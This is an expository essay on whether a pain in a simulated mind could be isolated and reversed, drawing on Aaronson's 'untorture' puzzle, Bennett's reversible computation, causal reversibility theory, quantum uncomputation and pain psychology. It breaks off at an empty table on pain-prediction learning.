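# Can Pain Be Separated from the Rest of a Mind and Undone by Itself?

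## What is the puzzle about undoing a pain?

The puzzle about undoing a pain belongs to ethics and the philosophy of mind, but it uses an idea from the theory of computing. Some computers can run backwards, so an operator can recover each earlier state from the one after it, all the way to the start. Suppose such a machine simulates a person in every detail that matters for thought and feeling. The operator tortures the simulated person for an hour, then runs the hour in reverse until the machine is in exactly the state it was in before the torture. The person therefore has no memory of the torture and no fear of the operator. The puzzle is whether the torture happened, and whether the person felt anything while the machine passed back through the same states of agony in reverse order.

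Some arguments about the moral importance of experience treat one pain as a piece of computation inside a larger mind. They assume that someone can run that piece, copy out its result and then run it backwards while the rest of the mind carries on. This is an isolated reversal. A whole-system reversal runs back everything that has interacted, including the person and the person's simulated surroundings. Isolated reversal is harder because people usually attend to a pain, plan around it and learn from it while it lasts.

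### Aaronson's "untorture"

The word "untorture" appears in Scott Aaronson's *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a 2014 talk at an IBM workshop on how the classical world arises from quantum mechanics. Aaronson, who studies the theory of quantum computers, told readers not to take the talk seriously and then answered their comments at length, so much of the argument is in the comments. Lee Corbin had already written about minds run backwards in 2001.

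He starts from the view, which he associates with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a mind is just a particular computational process, and asks what a process has to do to be conscious. One of his test cases is a quantum computer that simulates your brain by applying an operation U. To clear away leftover data, the operator then applies the inverse operation, U⁻¹, which reverses U step by step. The puzzle is what, if anything, you experience during U⁻¹. You might have the same thoughts and feelings a second time, perhaps altered by running in reverse. Or you might experience nothing during either operation, since U followed by U⁻¹ leaves everything as it was.

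If an hour of torture counts as −d when it first runs, the possible answers give very different totals. If the person suffers again on the way back, reversal doubles the harm to −2d, so anyone who hopes to help a victim by reversal needs to rule this out first. If the way back is blank, the harm stays at −d, and the operator has removed only the after-effects. The total is zero if the way back somehow contributes +d, or if completing the round trip means that nobody suffered on the way out either.

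In his talk, Aaronson explores the idea that a system must do something irreversible to be conscious. He grants that this seems to make it fine to kill or torture a perfectly reversible system, even if it pleads eloquently. But he replies that killing and torture lose much of their meaning for such a system, because its operator can restore it from a backup, or even rewind it and so "uncompute" both the torture and the memory of it. Restoring from a backup is a reset, which overwrites the machine's memory with its earlier contents without retracing the steps in between, as rewinding would. A reset and a reversal finish in the same state and differ only in what the machine does on the way there. That difference could matter a great deal if experience is something a machine does.

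Members of the audience asked Aaronson whether destroying every record of an atrocity would mean that it never happened. He was willing to accept something like that, but he stressed that "every record" includes much more than books and witnesses. Even if the books were burned and the witnesses silenced, the air, the soil and the light leaving the earth would still carry traces. Erasure in the physicist's sense means running the whole physical history backwards. A surgical patient who wakes with no memory of pain is therefore a poor model of untorture, because the patient's body and the operating theatre still bear traces of what happened.

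Several commenters raised moral questions. Daniel Freeman accepted that a copy of himself, simulated in a sealed and reversible machine, would have experience just like his own, but he could not see why running a torture there was any worse than writing down the simulation's starting conditions. A commenter who signs as Resuna found it cowardly to make the reality of torture depend on evidence for it. Aaronson answered with the example of a planet destroyed by a supernova. Even if nobody ever learns what its inhabitants felt, their suffering was real, because faint light still carries the record into space. He would deny suffering only where physical law rules out any record, as when one branch of a quantum experiment contains the suffering and then merges with another branch without leaving a trace. If there was suffering even then, he added, the experimenters could make it up to the victims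 by simulating them again in a state of joy. But compensating the victims presupposes that they suffered, and a successful untorture would leave no suffering to compensate for.

Shmi Nux, in *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, shared the talk on LessWrong, an online forum, and condensed the puzzle into two questions: whether the torture happened, and what the untorture feels like. One participant asked how far the reversal goes and whether some imprint or trauma might remain. Another replied that this kind of reversibility "goes all the way", leaving no memory, trauma or imprint. That reply defines reversibility but leaves open whether something that left no imprint was an experience.

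One participant in the same thread described a case in which something does survive. A simulated person sits in a room with a sheet of paper instructing them to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. Once the person has written out a proof, the operator records it and runs the entire simulation backwards. The operator then has a proof that nobody in the simulation remembers finding. Another participant objected that a process which leaves a record behind has not been fully reversible, and the two never agreed. Who is right depends on how uncomputation works. This technique runs a reversible computation backwards to clear its intermediate results, usually after copying out the answer. If the simulated person spent an hour in agony instead of an hour doing mathematics, the only remnant of the torture would be a result that somebody wanted.

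In the Riemann case, the whole room goes back to its earlier state, including the author and the paper. Aaronson comes closer to handling the suffering alone in an exchange with a commenter named Stephen, who wanted to simulate the people a plan would affect to find out whether it would hurt them. If the plan was harmful, a faithful simulation would hurt the people inside it. One solution Aaronson considered was to remove only their subjective suffering and keep their outward behaviour the same. But he asked how confident anyone should be that the suffering was there before, if a bit of extra code could remove it. His doubt concerns deletion, but it also applies to isolated reversal, which assumes the same boundary between the suffering and the rest of the mind.

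### Pain, computation and moral status

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, whatever material carries out that role. For a functionalist, a state is a pain because injury tends to cause it and it tends to cause distress, avoidance and the wish for it to stop. In principle, silicon could fill this role as well as nerve cells do. A familiar objection is that a simulated storm makes nobody wet, so there is no reason a simulated pain should hurt. Aaronson gives a reply taken from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, that a simulation of multiplication really does multiply. Functionalists think pain is like multiplication in this respect.

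The role has to be rich enough, but it is hard to say how rich. Gabriel Nivasch, another of Aaronson's commenters, sketched a program that adds one to a variable called "pain" whenever a rock hits it and prints a cry when the count reaches five. Does the program feel pain, and would it matter if the programmer renamed the variable "a"? On a functionalist view, the new name changes nothing because only the role counts, and this counter's role is far less rich than a toothache's.

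In *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, Anthony Aguirre describes a djinn who wants a human to suffer over and over, and who believes that the computational equivalent of a thing is just as good as the thing. The djinn has given up on finding out which computation the brain performs, so it closely simulates the brain's matter, confident that the simulation will include the right computation. This works for torture, but it doesn't work for an operator who wants to reverse only the pain, because the operator has to know which of the machine's steps are the pain.

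A pain episode here means one stretch of pain in one mind, from onset to end, together with whatever processing makes it up. Researchers divide pain into sensory and affective components. When you burn a finger, the sensory component includes the pain's location, quality (hot, stinging) and intensity. The affective component is the unpleasantness, which makes you want the pain to stop. Most of what people find bad about pain seems to lie in the affective component, so an operator who reversed the sensory processing but left the unpleasantness would do the victim little good.

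Ordinary computing throws information away. If a machine adds two numbers and keeps only the sum, 5, nobody can tell whether it started from 2 and 3 or from 1 and 4. In reversible computation, every step keeps enough information to be inverted. The machine turns the pair 2 and 3 into the pair 2 and 5, and subtracting 2 from 5 recovers the 3. Aaronson imagines billions of people simulating a brain by passing slips of paper to one another, taking several years to simulate one second of thought. If they do something terrible to the simulated mind, he suggests, they could undo it by passing the slips in the other direction. This would take further work and time. A contributor to *Negentropy Overrated?*, an online exchange about the long-term limits of computing, makes the general point that a reversible computer must uncompute its intermediate results to avoid giving off waste heat, which takes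 extra time.

Moral status is the standing of a being whose interests count for their own sake, while the badness of an episode is how bad one stretch of that being's life is. A patient at the dentist has full moral status and a minor pain, and that status doesn't change when the pain stops. Aaronson's talk is mostly about which systems are conscious at all, a question that bears on status. If the simulated person was never conscious, there was no suffering to undo. Untorture is interesting if the person is conscious and can suffer, and it concerns the badness of a single hour. (Being conscious may not be enough, as a commenter called AdamT pointed out to Aaronson, because a system might have experiences of some kind and still be incapable of pain.) Freeman's comment shows that someone can judge status and badness separately. He accepts that his simulated copy has experience like his own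 but denies that torturing it reversibly is wrong at all.

### The argument in four premises

With these ideas in place, the argument for undoing a pain runs as follows.

1. A pain episode is some computation.
2. That computation affects the rest of the mind only through its output.
3. So someone can run the computation, keep its output and undo its interior.
4. What someone has undone in this way does not count, or the undoing cancels it.

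Conclusion: suffering can be cancelled, or else its badness does not lie in the computation.

Accepting all four premises means accepting that an operator can let a pain have its effect, save the result, and reverse the rest of the computation, leaving no suffering to count. Someone who finds this incredible can instead question the premises. If the badness remains after the operator has reversed every step of the computation, it seems to belong to something other than the computation, and anyone who placed it there needs to explain how it can remain.

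Premise 1 applies functionalism to pain and treats pain's functional role as a computation. That computation has to include the affective component of pain as well as the sensory one, or it will leave out what made the episode bad.

Premise 2 needs three terms. The interior of a process is the set of states between its input and its output. A process is output-mediated if its interior affects the rest of the system only through a specified output. Any other effect of the interior on the rest of the system is a side effect. Suppose a cook touches a hot pan, and the rest of her mind only ever receives one signal from the pain: pull the hand away, urgency seven out of ten. Her pain is then output-mediated. If the pain also makes her lose count of the eggs and leaves her nervous around the stove, and these effects don't come through the signal, they are side effects and premise 2 is false of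 her. *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* includes a thought experiment that assumes an equally clean division, in which what a tortured person feels is worked out using stored tables for the conscious thoughts and a full simulation for the rest of the brain.

The "so" in premise 3 matters. If the cook's pain has no side effects, the operator can copy the signal, run the interior back and leave her with the right conclusion about the pan. But if the pain has made her lose count of the eggs, running back the pain alone does not restore the count. The operator would also have to reverse the lost count and anything she did because of it, and the isolated reversal would start to grow towards a reversal of the whole system.

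Premise 4 covers several claims. One is that the pain, once undone, never took place. Another is that it took place but carries no moral weight. A third is that it took place and carried moral weight, but the backward run offsets it by an equal amount. All three make the total zero, and a defender of any of them has to answer the objection that the backward run hurts too.

Premises 1 to 3 depend on facts about computation and pain. We can look for side effects in a program by tracing what each part reads and writes, and in people by studying how pain affects attention and memory. Premise 4 depends on theories of experience and value. Inspecting the machine afterwards will not help us assess it, because the final state is the same whether the hour of torture was cancelled, merely forgotten or suffered twice.

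## When can one part of a running computation be undone by itself?

Quantum programmers routinely undo small calculations inside a larger program, using a method that Charles Bennett published in 1973. Premise 3 of the argument assumes that this method would also work on a pain. But Bennett designed it for a machine in which nothing else uses the calculation's intermediate results, and a pain may not meet that condition.

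### Landauer on erasure

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer asked whether computers have to give off heat. He called a device logically irreversible if its output does not uniquely determine its inputs. His main example was the operation RESTORE TO ONE, which sets a memory cell to 1 whatever it held before.

Landauer pictured the cell as a particle in one of two valleys separated by a hill, with the left valley standing for 0 and the right for 1. To set the cell to 1, someone who knows that the particle is on the left can push it over the hill and recover on the way down all the energy used on the way up. Someone who knows that it is already on the right can leave it alone. But a computer normally applies the same push in both cases, and Landauer showed that without friction no single push can bring the particle to rest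 on the right from either valley. Frictionless motion is reversible, so if one push worked for both cases, its reverse would have to send a particle at rest on the right to two different places. With friction the operation is easy, because the difference between the two histories is lost as heat. For a cell equally likely to hold 0 or 1, the minimum heat is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

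A machine that never erased anything would avoid giving off this heat. Landauer described a small device that computes "p and q" reversibly by leaving p and q in place and writing the answer in a third cell. He doubted that anyone could build a useful computer this way. A long program would fill the memory with intermediate results, and each operation would need a fresh cell already set to 0. Setting all those cells to 0 beforehand is also erasure, so the heat would be given off before the program starts instead of while it runs.

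### Bennett's method

Bennett showed in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* that a computer can remove the record of its own steps without the heat it must give off to clear a tape of random data. The record isn't random, because the machine produced it by known rules, and it can follow those rules backwards.

Suppose a machine works out the last digit of a number's square. Given 7, it computes 49 and keeps the 9. Throwing away the 4 would be irreversible, so the machine writes it on a separate history tape. The machine then copies the 9 onto a blank output tape and runs the earlier steps backwards. It takes the 4 off the history tape to make 49 again, then turns 49 back into 7.

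| Stage | Working tape | History tape | Output tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x = 7 | blank | blank |
| Compute | f(x) = 9 | 4 | blank |
| Copy the answer | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Run the first stage backwards | x = 7 | blank | 9 |

Without the copy, the backward run would turn the answer back into the question, and the answer would be lost. Copying adds the answer to a blank tape. The machine doesn't need to keep a history of this step, because subtracting the answer would make the tape blank again.

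The machine finishes with both x and f(x), and it usually has to keep x. The inputs 7 and 3 both give 9, for example, so the input couldn't be recovered from the 9 alone. Bennett showed how to remove the input as well when the output determines it. The machine uses a second program to compute a new copy of the input from the output, uses this copy to cancel the old one, and then runs the second program backwards to remove the new copy.

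Reversibility requires extra time and memory. Bennett's machine takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary one, and a job of ν steps needs about ν entries on the history tape. To save memory, the machine can divide the job into segments and clear the history after each one, keeping only a snapshot of its working memory at each boundary. For a job of a million steps that uses 100 squares of working tape, 100 segments minimize temporary storage. Each segment needs 10,000 history entries and the snapshots take up another 10,000 squares, so the total falls from a million squares to 20,000. In general, the minimum is 2√(νs), where s is the size of a snapshot. But the snapshots are also leftover data, and to remove them the machine has to run the entire sequence of segments in reverse, so in total it carries out every original step twice forwards and twice backwards.

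Bennett improved the trade-off in 1989 by nesting segments inside larger segments. According to *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017), a computation that would otherwise take time T and memory S needs time proportional to T^(1+ε) and memory proportional to S log T with this method. The designer can make ε as small as they like, but a smaller ε increases the constant factor in the memory. With unlimited time, a reversible computation needs almost no extra memory. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites a proof that reversible machines can solve the same problems as ordinary deterministic machines within the same memory bounds.

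These savings matter for the puzzle about pain because the machine saves memory by repeating the intermediate steps. *Negentropy Overrated?* includes a trace of the nested method for a polynomial applied 128 times in a row. The machine needed only eleven times the memory for one application, but it took about 2,100 steps where an ordinary machine would take 128. If each step were a moment of agony, an operator who was short of memory would run the agony about sixteen times, partly forwards and partly backwards. If each run hurts, the amount of pain therefore depends on which version of Bennett's method the operator uses.

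### What output-mediated means exactly

While Bennett's machine is working, nothing else reads the history tape. In a mind, other processes run at the same time and may use the pain's intermediate states. A formal definition of "output-mediated" has to rule this out.

Let p be the interior of the process, r the rest of the system and y the output. In a system where everything can affect everything else, the next state of r depends on the present states of both:

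r(t+1) = R(p(t), r(t))

The process is output-mediated if p drops out of this rule, so that r receives y at one moment, T, and otherwise develops by itself:

r(t+1) = R(r(t)) when t is not T

r(T+1) = D(r(T), y)

The rest of the system normally develops by rule R and takes in the output by rule D. Every later state of r then depends on p only through y.

The definition suggests a test in which we run the system twice, starting the rest of it in the same state each time. On the second run, we alter the interior directly but keep y and its time of delivery the same. If r ever differs between the runs, the process has a side effect. For the cook with the hot pan, we would replace the processing of her burn with any other processing that ends in the same signal at the same moment. If the burn is output-mediated, the rest of her mind will go through the same states as before.

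Processes can fail this test in several ways:

- **Shared memory.** The pain process uses memory cells that also hold the count of the eggs. When it writes to them, the count changes, although the signal about the pan contains nothing about eggs.
- **Reads of intermediate values.** The part of the cook's mind that makes plans checks how bad the pain is before the final signal is ready, and decides to give up on the omelette.
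- **Timing and resource use.** The signal arrives after five seconds instead of two, or the pain process takes so much of the processor that everything else slows down. Heat is another route. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* describes a 2022 analysis by Hannah Earley, who found that even reversible computers must give off some heat, and more of it the faster they run.
- **Feedback during the run.** The cook feels the first sting, tells herself it isn't serious, and the pain eases. The rest of her mind has responded to the interior before any output existed, and has then changed what the interior did next.

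Even if r hasn't read anything from p, it can still send something to p. For example, a cook who happens to start humming might dull her pain by accident. Her humming doesn't violate the definition, but it becomes an input to the pain process, so an operator will need a record of it to run the process backwards.

A defender of premise 2 can repair any of these failures by counting the extra influence as part of the output. If the planner reads the pain's strength halfway through, for example, y can include that reading. But each repair makes y a fuller record of the process, so an operator who keeps y keeps more of the pain. If y includes every state of p, the process is output-mediated by definition, and the output still preserves everything that clearing the interior removes. Human pain seems to need many such repairs, since it interrupts attention and changes what people learn.

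### What the operator needs in order to run a process back

Isolated reversal requires the following conditions:

1. Each step of the process has an inverse, given the inputs to that step.
2. Those inputs are still available, with the values they had when the step ran.
3. Nothing outside the process has written to p in the meantime.

Careful programming can meet condition 1, because Bennett showed how to make any step invertible by saving the information it would otherwise discard. Conditions 2 and 3 depend on how the rest of the system behaves.

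*Reversible Agents* (Hanson 1992) explains why condition 2 is hard to meet for anything that has to deal with a changing world. Hanson imagines a robot, run by a reversible computer, that searches a maze for food and records where it finds walls. Once it has eaten, it can retrace its path and undo each measurement until its memory shows that it has eaten but not where. This is a small example of an isolated reversal, with "I have eaten" as the output. But if the walls have moved since the robot measured them, repeating the measurements backwards no longer undoes them. The robot must then either keep an out-of-date record or erase it and give off heat. Hanson thought this might be the largest unavoidable burden on such a robot.

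His remedy was to reverse early. When the robot reaches a dead end, it can undo its detailed measurements while backing out and leave a single "dead end" tag at the entrance to the path. The tag takes little memory and stays accurate for longer than the measurements would. An operator could try something similar with pain by reversing each moment of it as soon as it had served its purpose, before the injury or the rest of the mind had changed much. This would leave less time for side effects to build up, but it would not undo those that had already happened.

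The other way to meet condition 2 is to keep a log of inputs. One participant in *Negentropy Overrated?* suggested that a reversible simulator could run a being backwards with little extra data if someone had recorded its original sensory input. For a single pain inside a mind, the log would also have to include everything the rest of the mind had sent to the pain process, such as expectations, reassurance and shifts of attention.

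### A worked example with three registers

A register is a named piece of memory that holds one number. Suppose register d holds the damage to the cook's finger, p holds her pain and a holds the attention she has left for other things. The damage is 5, the pain starts at 0 and the attention starts at 10. The program has two steps. The pain step adds d to p, and the attention step subtracts p from a.

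| | d | p | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the moment of injury | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| After the pain step | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| After the attention step | 5 | 5 | 5 |

To reverse the pain alone, the operator subtracts d from p, which returns p to exactly 0. This works because all three conditions hold: subtraction undoes addition, d is still 5, and nothing else has written to p. But the conditions guarantee only that the operator can clear p. Attention stays at 5, so the cook is still distracted by the pain after her pain register returns to 0.

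If the operator now tries to undo the attention step as well, its inverse adds p to a, but p is 0, so a stays at 5. By clearing the pain first, the operator has lost the number needed to undo the distraction. The only way to get it back by reversible steps is to run the pain step again, which returns p to 5. The operator can then add p to a, which makes 10, and subtract d from p, which makes 0. This restores both values, but the cook has gone through the pain step a second time.

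It's much easier to undo the steps in reverse order. If the operator undoes the attention step first, a goes from 5 back to 10 while p is still 5. Subtracting d from p then returns the pain to 0, and both registers have the values they had before the injury.

| What the operator does | d | p | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoes the pain step alone | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Undoes the attention step, then the pain step | 5 | 0 | 10 |
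| Does the same after d has changed to 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

In the last row the finger has begun to heal, and the damage has fallen to 3 before the operator starts. Undoing the attention step still works because it uses only p. But subtracting d from p now leaves a pain of 2, which corresponds to no injury the cook ever had. The operator could avoid this by saving the original value of d, as condition 2 requires.

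### Clearing the pain, withdrawing its output and leaving no difference

"Undoing a pain" can mean several things, and to distinguish them we add two registers to the example. The first, y, holds the output, a copy of p, and the attention step now reads y instead of p. This makes the pain output-mediated, because nothing outside it uses p except through y. The second, c, holds the cook's count of eggs, which starts at 20 and rises by a, the attention she has to spare. With her full attention she would count ten more eggs, but with the burn she counts only five.

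| | d | p | y | a | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the moment of injury | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| After pain, output, attention and counting | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Operator clears the interior | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Operator also withdraws the output and its effects | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| The pain had never run | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Bennett's method clears the interior, which returns p to 0 and keeps y. Being output-mediated helps because no other register has picked up anything from p that isn't already in y. In the earlier version, the attention step read p directly, so clearing p left a trace of the interior in a. But the operator still has to keep the inputs, because the definition of output-mediated restricts only what p does to the rest of the system, not what the rest of the system does to d. If d has fallen to 3, clearing an output-mediated pain still leaves 2 behind,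 as it did in the earlier version.

Withdrawing the output is a larger job, because the cook has already acted on it. The operator has to take the new eggs off the count, restore her attention, cancel y against p and only then clear p. A process can be output-mediated and still have enormous effects, as a fire alarm does. Hanson came across the same problem with messages between robots. If the sender still has a record of what it sent, the two robots can "unsend" the message, and the receiver can reverse any computation that used it. If the sender has already cleared its record, the receiver has to use energy to erase the message. In the cook's case, p is the sender's record, so an operator who may want to withdraw the output later shouldn't clear the interior yet.

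Leaving the rest of the system as if the process had never run is harder still, because reversal only restores an earlier state. When the operator reverses every step, the count goes back to 20, where it stood when the cook was burned. If she had never felt the pain, she would have counted to 30 by now. To get her there, the operator has to run the counting step forward again with her full attention restored. In a real kitchen, the operator would also have to replay everything else that reached her in the meantime, including the radio and the customers, and adjust whatever she would have done differently.

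Premise 3 is limited to what the row with p at 0 and y at 5 shows. It follows from premise 2 if the steps are invertible and the inputs have been kept. In that row the cook is still distracted and has still lost five eggs, so anyone who says this operation cancels the pain's badness has to say whether those effects were part of what made the pain bad.

### Undoing consequences first

When a computation has only a handful of steps, the operator can undo it by reversing them in order, starting with the last. This rule is needlessly strict when many processes run side by side. If the refrigerator's motor switched on after the cook burned her finger, the operator can undo the burn without first switching off the refrigerator.

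In 2004, Vincent Danos and Jean Krivine gave a better rule for a reversible version of CCS, a mathematical notation for processes that run side by side and communicate. Their rule lets the system undo an event whenever that event could have come last in an equivalent ordering of the same history. Researchers now call this causal-consistent reversibility. Informally, the system can undo any action once it has undone that action's consequences.

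*An Axiomatic Theory for Reversible Computation* (Lanese, Phillips and Ulidowski, 2023) splits the informal idea into two requirements. Causal safety means that no one can reverse an action until they have reversed every action it caused. Causal liveness means that the system must allow actions to be reversed in any order that respects causal safety, even if it isn't the exact reverse of the order in which they happened. In the example, subtracting d from p while attention is still at 5 breaks causal safety, and refusing to undo the burn until the refrigerator has switched off would break causal liveness.

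Lanese and colleagues' theory starts from a system's possible states, the transitions between them, and a relation that specifies which transitions are independent of each other. If two independent transitions are possible from the same state, the system can take them in either order and reach the same final state. Two histories are equivalent if you can turn one into the other by swapping neighbouring independent steps and by inserting or deleting a step immediately followed by its reverse. From a few axioms of this kind, they prove that any two histories with the same starting and final states are equivalent. This property, causal consistency, was the usual standard for a well-behaved reversible system. They argue that it doesn't capture the informal idea by itself, and they give examples in which it doesn't coincide with causal safety and causal liveness. Under slightly stronger axioms,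 they show that a system can undo an action exactly when that action is independent of everything that came after it.

Two steps can fail to be independent even if the first didn't cause the second. The cook's pain didn't cause her finger to heal from 5 to 3, but the two are not independent, because the pain would have been 3 instead of 5 if the healing had come first. So the operator must either undo the healing before undoing the pain or have kept the original value of d. Condition 2 is therefore a special case of the general rule.

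Another of their results gives a way to recognise a bad reversal. In a system that satisfies the axioms, going backwards never leads to a state that the system couldn't have reached by going forwards from its starting point. Programmers who use reversal for debugging rely on this to find only bugs that could really occur. The simple three-register program can reach three states going forwards, and none of them has a pain of 0 with an attention of 5. An operator who reverses the pain alone puts the cook into that state, which her program could never have produced from that start. In a richer mind, some other distraction might lead to the same numbers, so the state might not look strange from outside. But it would not have come about that way, and if the cook tried to work out why she was distracted, she might find no reason or make one up.

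The same rule determines how large an isolated reversal has to be. The operator lists every step that used the pain's intermediate states, then every step that used the results of those steps, and continues until the list stops growing. For a sum inside a spreadsheet, the list may be short. If the cook's pain has affected her attention, and her attention affects everything she perceives and remembers, the list soon includes most of what her mind has done since the burn. Once she has spoken to a customer, it also includes some of what the customer's mind has done.

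This work is a limited guide to minds. Lanese and colleagues assume that every transition has a reverse and leave systems with irreversible actions for a later stage of analysis. Their axioms are meant for programming languages and formal models, where someone can check which steps are independent. A successor, *Concurrency, Causality and Conflict via Independence in Reversible Calculi* (2026), shows that the axioms hold for two further models of communicating processes. Nobody has a comparable list of independent steps for a brain, so an operator can learn from the theory what to look for, but not how much of the brain's activity is made up of such steps.

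### Reversal and reset

Instead of reversing the computation, an operator can write a 0 directly into the pain register. This reset requires no history, inverse steps or record of the damage. It works even after d has changed to 3, when subtraction would leave 2. To restore a register that doesn't start at 0, the operator needs only a saved copy of its earlier contents.

A reset is easy because it doesn't depend on how the register got its value. Whether p is 5 or 2, the result is 0. It is Landauer's RESTORE TO ONE with 0 and 1 swapped, and it normally gives off heat for the same reason. Landauer noted that if the operator already knows what the register holds, a procedure designed for that value can clear it without giving off the minimum heat otherwise required. Bennett's backward run clears all of a calculation's intermediate results this way, since the steps that produced them determine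 their values.

Bennett found the contrast between reversal and reset in living cells. The enzyme RNA polymerase builds a strand of messenger RNA by copying DNA one unit at a time. Under the right chemical conditions, it would reverse this process, checking each unit of the RNA against the DNA before removing it. Cells dispose of RNA with other enzymes that break up the strand without checking it against anything, which is closer to a reset. This uses more energy, but Bennett suggested that the speed and flexibility are worth the extra energy to the cell.

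For the cook, resetting only p has the same defect as reversing only p, because her attention stays at 5. The operator can also reset her attention, the egg count, and anything else the pain has affected, but must either know which registers those are or restore the entire system from a backup and lose everything it has done since. Resetting avoids the ordering problem, because resetting one register doesn't use the contents of another, but the problem of finding all the side effects remains.

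An operator who worries that the backward run might be painful also has a moral reason to prefer a reset, which skips that run, even though a reset gives off some heat.

### Leftovers in a quantum computer

On an ordinary computer, an operator who doesn't clear the interior wastes some memory, but the leftover numbers do no harm if nothing reads them. On a quantum computer, they can change the results of later steps even if nothing reads them, so quantum programmers have had to work out when uncomputation is safe.

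A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, such as (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. A standard operation called the Hadamard gate turns this particular combination into a plain 0, so a measurement afterwards will give 0 every time. Now suppose that an earlier step has copied the qubit's value into a temporary qubit. The pair is in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, in which neither qubit has a state of its own. Physicists call such qubits entangled. If the program applies the Hadamard gate to the first qubit now, the state becomes:

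(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ − |11⟩)/2

Measuring the first qubit will give 0 only half the time because the temporary copy is entangled with it, even though the program never used the copy. If the program uncomputes the copy before applying the gate, the temporary qubit returns to 0, the entanglement goes away and the first qubit again gives 0 every time.

Throwing the temporary qubit away or overwriting it with a reset doesn't help, because the first qubit then behaves as though someone had measured it. Uncomputation avoids this on a quantum computer by removing the link between the two qubits.

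Programmers used to write these uncomputation steps by hand and could easily get them wrong. Silq, a language that Benjamin Bichsel and colleagues introduced in 2020, inserts them automatically. *A Survey of Quantum Programming Languages* (2026) gives the example of a function that uses a helper variable, x, to raise one number to the power of another. When the function finishes, Silq uncomputes x, which disentangles it from the other values so that the program can discard it. Silq does this only for functions that treat their arguments as read-only and that neither create nor destroy quantum combinations. The first restriction keeps the inputs available, as condition 2 requires, and the second ensures that the program can recompute the temporary value from those inputs and so cancel it.

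Silq's rules reject some temporary values that a program could safely clear. *Twist* (2022) compares Silq with another quantum language and finds that Silq can automatically uncompute a qubit only within the part of the program that introduced it. When a function receives a qubit from elsewhere, Silq cannot determine whether the qubit is free of entanglement and safe to discard, because that depends on what happened to the qubit before the function received it.

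Assignments cause a further difficulty because they let a program change a variable's value partway through, as healing changed d from 5 to 3. *Qurts* (2024) finds that they make Silq puzzling, and presents a language that gives each temporary qubit a lifetime, the stretch of the program during which it is safe to uncompute the qubit. After that, the programmer can no longer drop the qubit and rely on the language to uncompute it.

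These languages can check whether uncomputation is safe because the programmer declares what each function reads, what it changes and how long its values last. To undo one pain inside a simulated mind, an operator would need the same information about that pain. Aguirre's djinn only copies the brain's matter, so it wouldn't have this information.

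## How closely is pain tied to the rest of thinking?

To undo a single pain, an operator has to know how the pain and the rest of the mind have changed each other. Psychologists have studied effects in both directions, often by applying painful heat to volunteers while they do something else. Their results bear directly on premise 2, which says that a pain affects the rest of the mind only through its output, although they were not trying to learn whether a pain could be reversed.

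### Pain interrupts other tasks

When the cook burns her finger, the pain makes her lose count of the eggs. In 1999, Chris Eccleston and Geert Crombez called this the interruptive function of pain. *The impact of pain on memory*, a study of people with chronic back pain or migraine, explains that pain shifts attention to itself and overrides whatever else the person was doing, so that they can get away from danger quickly. In chronic pain the danger has usually passed, but the interruptions continue, and they may contribute to the memory problems that many patients report.

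Researchers measure how pain interrupts thinking by asking volunteers to do the same task with and without a painful stimulus. *Pain, decisions, and actions* mentions the Stroop task as one example, in which people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word itself, which may spell a different colour. Volunteers in pain are slower and less accurate at tasks like this.

Pain disrupts some kinds of thinking more than others. According to *The Disruptive Effects of Pain on Complex Cognitive Performance and Executive Control*, one team tested the effect of painful heat on seven types of attention and found that it affected three: switching between tasks, attending to two things at once, and attention span. *Effects of Brief Mindfulness Interventions* reports that researchers find interference more consistently when a task divides attention or uses working memory, which holds information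 in mind for a short time. An operator would find these effects harder to trace and repair than a reduced ability to name colours, because the way the cook divides her attention affects what she notices, which in turn affects what she later remembers.

How strongly pain interrupts attention also depends on more than the heat. *Tonic pain reduces autonomic responses and EEG functional connectivity* notes that pain disrupts attention more when it is new, unpredictable, threatening or intense. *Phasic and Tonic Pain Differentially Impact the Interruptive Function of Pain* adds anxiety, task difficulty and a tendency to expect the worst. It also cites evidence that the effect is specific to pain and doesn't come only from how unpleasant the stimulus is.

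The usual explanation is that the pain and the task compete for a limited capacity for attention. This could happen in two ways, and the difference matters a great deal for premise 2. The pain process may send out a message, "attend to the finger, urgency seven", and the cook may lose count of the eggs in response to that output. Or working out how much the finger hurts may use up capacity that she needs for counting, so that losing count is a side effect and would happen even if the message never arrived. Comparing people in pain with people who are not in pain won't show which explanation is right, because the heat changes both the message and the work that produces it. An experimenter would need to vary the work while keeping the message the same, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that in a living person.

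The experiments do rule out the simplest version of premise 2, in which a pain runs separately from the rest of the mind and outputs a single result at the end. People do worse at the task while the pain is still going on, so it must be sending output to the rest of the mind throughout.

### Pain as a teaching signal

What someone learns from pain can last for years. Seymour (2019), in *Pain*, argues that learning is the main reason the pain system evolved as it did. His example is a child who touches a hot stove. Pulling the hand away limits the burn, but the child benefits much more from avoiding stoves afterwards.

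To learn from a pain, the child has to work out which action led to it. If five actions in a row end in pain, any of them could have been the mistake. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. Seymour thinks the brain solves it in roughly the way that a reinforcement-learning program does. The program stores a prediction of future pain for each situation and checks it at every step against what comes next:

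error = (pain received + prediction at the next step) − prediction at this step

It then corrects the earlier prediction by a fraction of the error. Because it checks each prediction against the next, the warning gradually moves back to the earliest reliable sign of trouble.

Suppose the cook's routine is to light the burner, put away her cloth and reach for the pan, whose handle burns her with a pain of 8. Her predictions all start at 0, and she corrects each one by half the error.

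| Prediction of pain | Lighting the burner | Putting away the cloth | Reaching for the pan |
|---|---|---|---|
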